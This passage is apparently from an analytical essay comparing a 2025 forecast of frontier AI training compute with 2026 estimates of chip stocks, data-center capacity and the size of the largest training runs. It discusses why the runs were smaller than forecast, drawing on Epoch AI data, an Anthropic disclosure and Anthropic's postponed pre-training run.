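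| Above 1e27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| Above 1e28 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 3 (0 to 8) |

Epoch AI's own extrapolation was similar at the lowest threshold, with around 30 models above 1e26 by the start of 2027. But Kumar and Manning's forecast of no models above 1e28 before 2028 looks hard to reconcile with Agent-2, especially since they borrowed from Dean. They averaged his 3.4x growth rate with the 6.3x they found in historical data, giving his three times the weight, and got 4.1x a year. They also used his training shares, but raised the share for the end of the period from 20 to 30 percent.

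The forecasts differ mainly in their starting points. Kumar and Manning put the total for all notable models released in 2023 at 1.35e26 FLOP and took GPT-4o, at 3.8e25, as the largest model of 2024. Dean estimated that OpenAI alone used about 1e27 FLOP for training that year. Growing at 4.1x a year, the 2023 total reaches about 4e28 in 2027, or 3e28 after the fall in the training share. A single model would need at least a quarter of that to pass 1e28, and Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest model would usually take less.

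Their count also leaves out models that companies train but don't release. Dean expected the leading company to delay its releases in 2027 because its best models would be more valuable for its own research, so a 2e28 FLOP model could exist that year without appearing in their count.

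## What had happened to chips and training runs by December 2026

By December 2026, the chips and the money had arrived about as fast as Dean expected, or slightly faster, though in 2025 most doubts about his forecast had been about whether they would arrive on time. But the largest training runs were probably still a small fraction of the size he forecast.

### Chips and data centers

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Dean's figures for annual production imply growth of 2.2x in 2025, 2.3x in 2026 and 2.4x in 2027, so production grew slightly faster than he expected. His 2.25x figure isn't comparable with Epoch's estimate because it covers all the chips in existence rather than only new ones.

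The world's stock of AI chips grew faster than Dean had forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly three times the level of a year earlier. Dean had forecast 18 million and growth of 2.1x. If a chip takes three months to go into service, about 16 million H100e of that total were running at the end of the year, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

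Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the stock has grown by an average of 3.3x a year since 2022, but that average includes the boom of 2023. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the stock grew 2.6x over the latest year, counted in 8-bit operations. At that rate it would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, compared with Dean's 40 million.

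| | Dean's forecast | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in annual chip production or sales | 2.2x to 2.4x | 2.5x |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | 20M sold, 12M to 16M running |
| Leading company's chips, late 2025 | 1.6M H100e | 1.7M H100e |
| Growth in that company's compute | 3.4x a year | 4x a year |
| Its spending on compute, 2026 | $30B to $40B | $50B |
| Its power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW planned |
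| World spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600B | Approaching $1T a year |

Dean's forecast came closest on the number of chips the leading company would have. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers' power capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the last figure and a likely mix of chips to estimate that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year imply a similar number. Dean's table of runs gives the leading company 9 percent of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million. If OpenAI's total kept growing 4x a year, it would have reached about 4.8 million H100e by the middle of Agent-2's training period, compared with 5.3 million in Dean's figures.

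The figures for the next year are plans and could slip. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Power would have to grow 2.5x a year for two more years to reach 12 GW by the end of 2027, which is one reading of "low double-digit".

Dean's assumption of a single leader has held up less well. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. The AI Futures Project now puts the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, down from three to nine in AI 2027.

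The largest single data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI (now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100e. In four months at 30 percent utilization, it could perform:

**1.5 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 1.05e7 seconds × 0.30 ≈ 5e27 FLOP**

One site could perform about 1.4e28 FLOP in a full year. It could train a model with Agent-1's compute (4e27 FLOP) in under four months, but one with Agent-2's (2e28 FLOP) would take about 17 months.

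Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3x a year, nearly as fast as Dean expected the leading company's total capacity to grow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, more than the 3 million that Dean expected the leading company to use for training at the end of 2027.

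### The size of the runs

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found compute "mostly on pace", except possibly for the size of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. It said it was extremely uncertain, because companies disclose so little about training.

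Epoch AI's database includes a larger run, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that it used about 5e26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok-3 and about eight times its estimate for GPT-4.5. The grading is consistent with these estimates only if GPT-4.5 used much more compute than Epoch thinks, or if the graders didn't count xAI as a leading company. The xAI figure is also disputed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, but calls them dubious and cites other estimates closer to 1e26.

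Much better evidence came on December 4, 2026, from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reported a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Three and a half years after GPT-4, these models had used less than five times its estimated training compute.

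The word "most" allows exceptions, and the largest models, the ones that matter for Dean's forecast, are the most likely exceptions. Nesov, who had questioned the forecast's timing in 2025, replied in backslashN's thread that the statement was consistent with higher figures for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest models of mid-2026. He thought several models in the Opus series, the tier below, were probably below the threshold.

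Before the disclosure, Nesov had put the strongest models of 2026 at about 1.3e27 FLOP. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to calculate that figure. By late 2025, each leading company had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity. If a company used 300 MW of it for pre-training, enough for about 200,000 H100s, those chips would perform 1.3e27 operations in 8-bit precision over three months at 40 percent utilization.

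After the disclosure, Nesov used a figure of 3e26 16-bit operations for Fable 5. He stated it conditionally ("if"), and it was still a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published the number. The change of units makes his revision look larger than it is. His earlier estimate is about 6.5e26 in the 16-bit units Dean uses, so he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware involved.

| | FLOP | Compared with 4e27 (Dean, Feb 2026) | Compared with 1e28 (Dean, late 2026) |
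|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 1e26 | Under 3% | Under 1% |
| Strongest 2026 models, Nesov's later figure | 3e26 | 8% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 13% | 5% |
| Strongest 2026 models, Nesov's earlier figure | 6.5e26 | 16% | 7% |

Even the highest of these figures is a sixth of the compute Dean expected by February 2026 and a fifteenth of what he expected by the end of the year. A twofold error in precision or utilization would not close the gap.

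This appears to conflict with Epoch AI's dashboard, which still shows training compute growing 5x a year. Extending that trend from GPT-4 gives about 8e27 FLOP in December 2026. If Grok 4 was still the largest run by then, training compute had grown by an average of only 2.4x a year since GPT-4. A run of 1.3e27 8-bit operations, which Epoch would record without adjustment, would raise that average to 3x.

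Epoch AI's dashboard probably reflects little of what happened in 2026. Its trend line goes back to 2020, so a few smaller runs at the end barely move it. Epoch also acknowledged, in a note to its May 2026 newsletter, that it had "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025". The trend is good evidence of how fast runs grew until then, but weak evidence that they kept growing at that rate.

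### Why the runs were smaller

The companies had enough chips for a run as large as Dean's Agent-1, which needs 650,000 H100e for seven months. A run of 3e26 FLOP needs about 95,000 H100e for four months at 30 percent utilization, less than a tenth of what Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. The forecast was wrong because of an assumption Dean had called a guess, that a company would spend 40 percent of its compute on training and put nearly all of that into one model.

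Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Nesov estimated in backslashN's thread that methods new in 2026 made pre-training about three times as efficient, so that a model as good as Fable 5 would now take about 1e26 FLOP instead of 3e26. Such gains let a company stay at the frontier with small runs, but the same methods would make a large run better too, so companies that chose small runs must also have had more valuable uses for the chips.

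Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that in 2025 OpenAI got more from extra post-training than from extra pre-training, but couldn't yet scale post-training up to the total compute of GPT-4.5. Doing so on top of an equally large pre-training run would have taken too long and used chips OpenAI needed for experiments. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably reverse the decline in training compute.

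Kaplan's comparisons show how much a developer can gain this way. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. The companies measure loss on different data, but each comparison is within one company.

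A move from pre-training to reinforcement learning can't account for the whole shortfall, though. Dean's totals include both, and so apparently does Anthropic's 1e26.

Experiments are a more promising explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software depends on research labour and on the compute available for testing ideas:

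**progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45**

If AI systems double the amount of research labour, progress with the same compute rises by 46 percent, and so does the value of each additional chip used for experiments. This gives a company whose researchers have capable AI assistants a reason to move chips from training to experiments. Dean expected this shift in 2027, but it may have started earlier. Tadepalli's argument is about incentives, and the formula doesn't show how many chips Anthropic moved.

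Demand for the chips was also strong. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Newer chips eased the pressure somewhat because they are much better at running models. Li estimated that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for raw computing power.

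xAI, which owned the largest AI data center in the world, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal was the clearest sign of what chips were worth outside training, because xAI preferred the rent to using those chips for a bigger run of its own.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. In its example, a company under no restrictions uses 66 percent of its compute for research and development that improves capabilities. Training, synthetic data and experiments add up to the same share in Dean's 2025 figures for 2026. The new figure is illustrative, and it doesn't show how much compute goes into a company's largest run, because the 66 percent could go to one enormous run or to thousands of small experiments.

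### What the companies may not have disclosed

Dean forecast the largest training run by any company, whether or not the company released the model. Anthropic's statement covers only its own released models. Google had enough chips for a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, although its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them.

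In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from this data that the loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Progress in capabilities didn't accelerate by as much. Larger training runs could explain the faster drop in loss, but so could better algorithms or data, and researchers haven't agreed on the cause.

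Anthropic's loss data also includes unreleased models. In backslashN's thread, Nesov suspected that even the strongest of these was trained with the newer methods rather than being much larger. He also thought one of the Opus models might have learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, that Opus model's FLOP count would leave out compute it benefited from, much as Dean's totals leave out synthetic data.

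Someone may therefore have carried out a run several times larger than any in the table. A hidden run of 1e28 seems unlikely, because on the four-month schedule it would take about 3.2 million H100e. That is most of the chips that even OpenAI is likely to have had in mid-2026, when serving customers also required chips.

### The run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's next large model will arrive too late for Dean's date in any case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for legislation to slow frontier development and described steps Anthropic had already taken. It had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security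 of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision.

Nesov expected this model to be larger than Fable 5 and guessed that its initial pre-training would take about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit operations. Before Kaplan's disclosure, he had expected 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit operations, or 3e27 in Dean's units. A four-month run starting in January would end in May 2027. Without the delay, the run might have finished by the end of March, when Agent-2 finishes training in Dean's forecast, but it would have been about a thirteenth of Agent-2's size.
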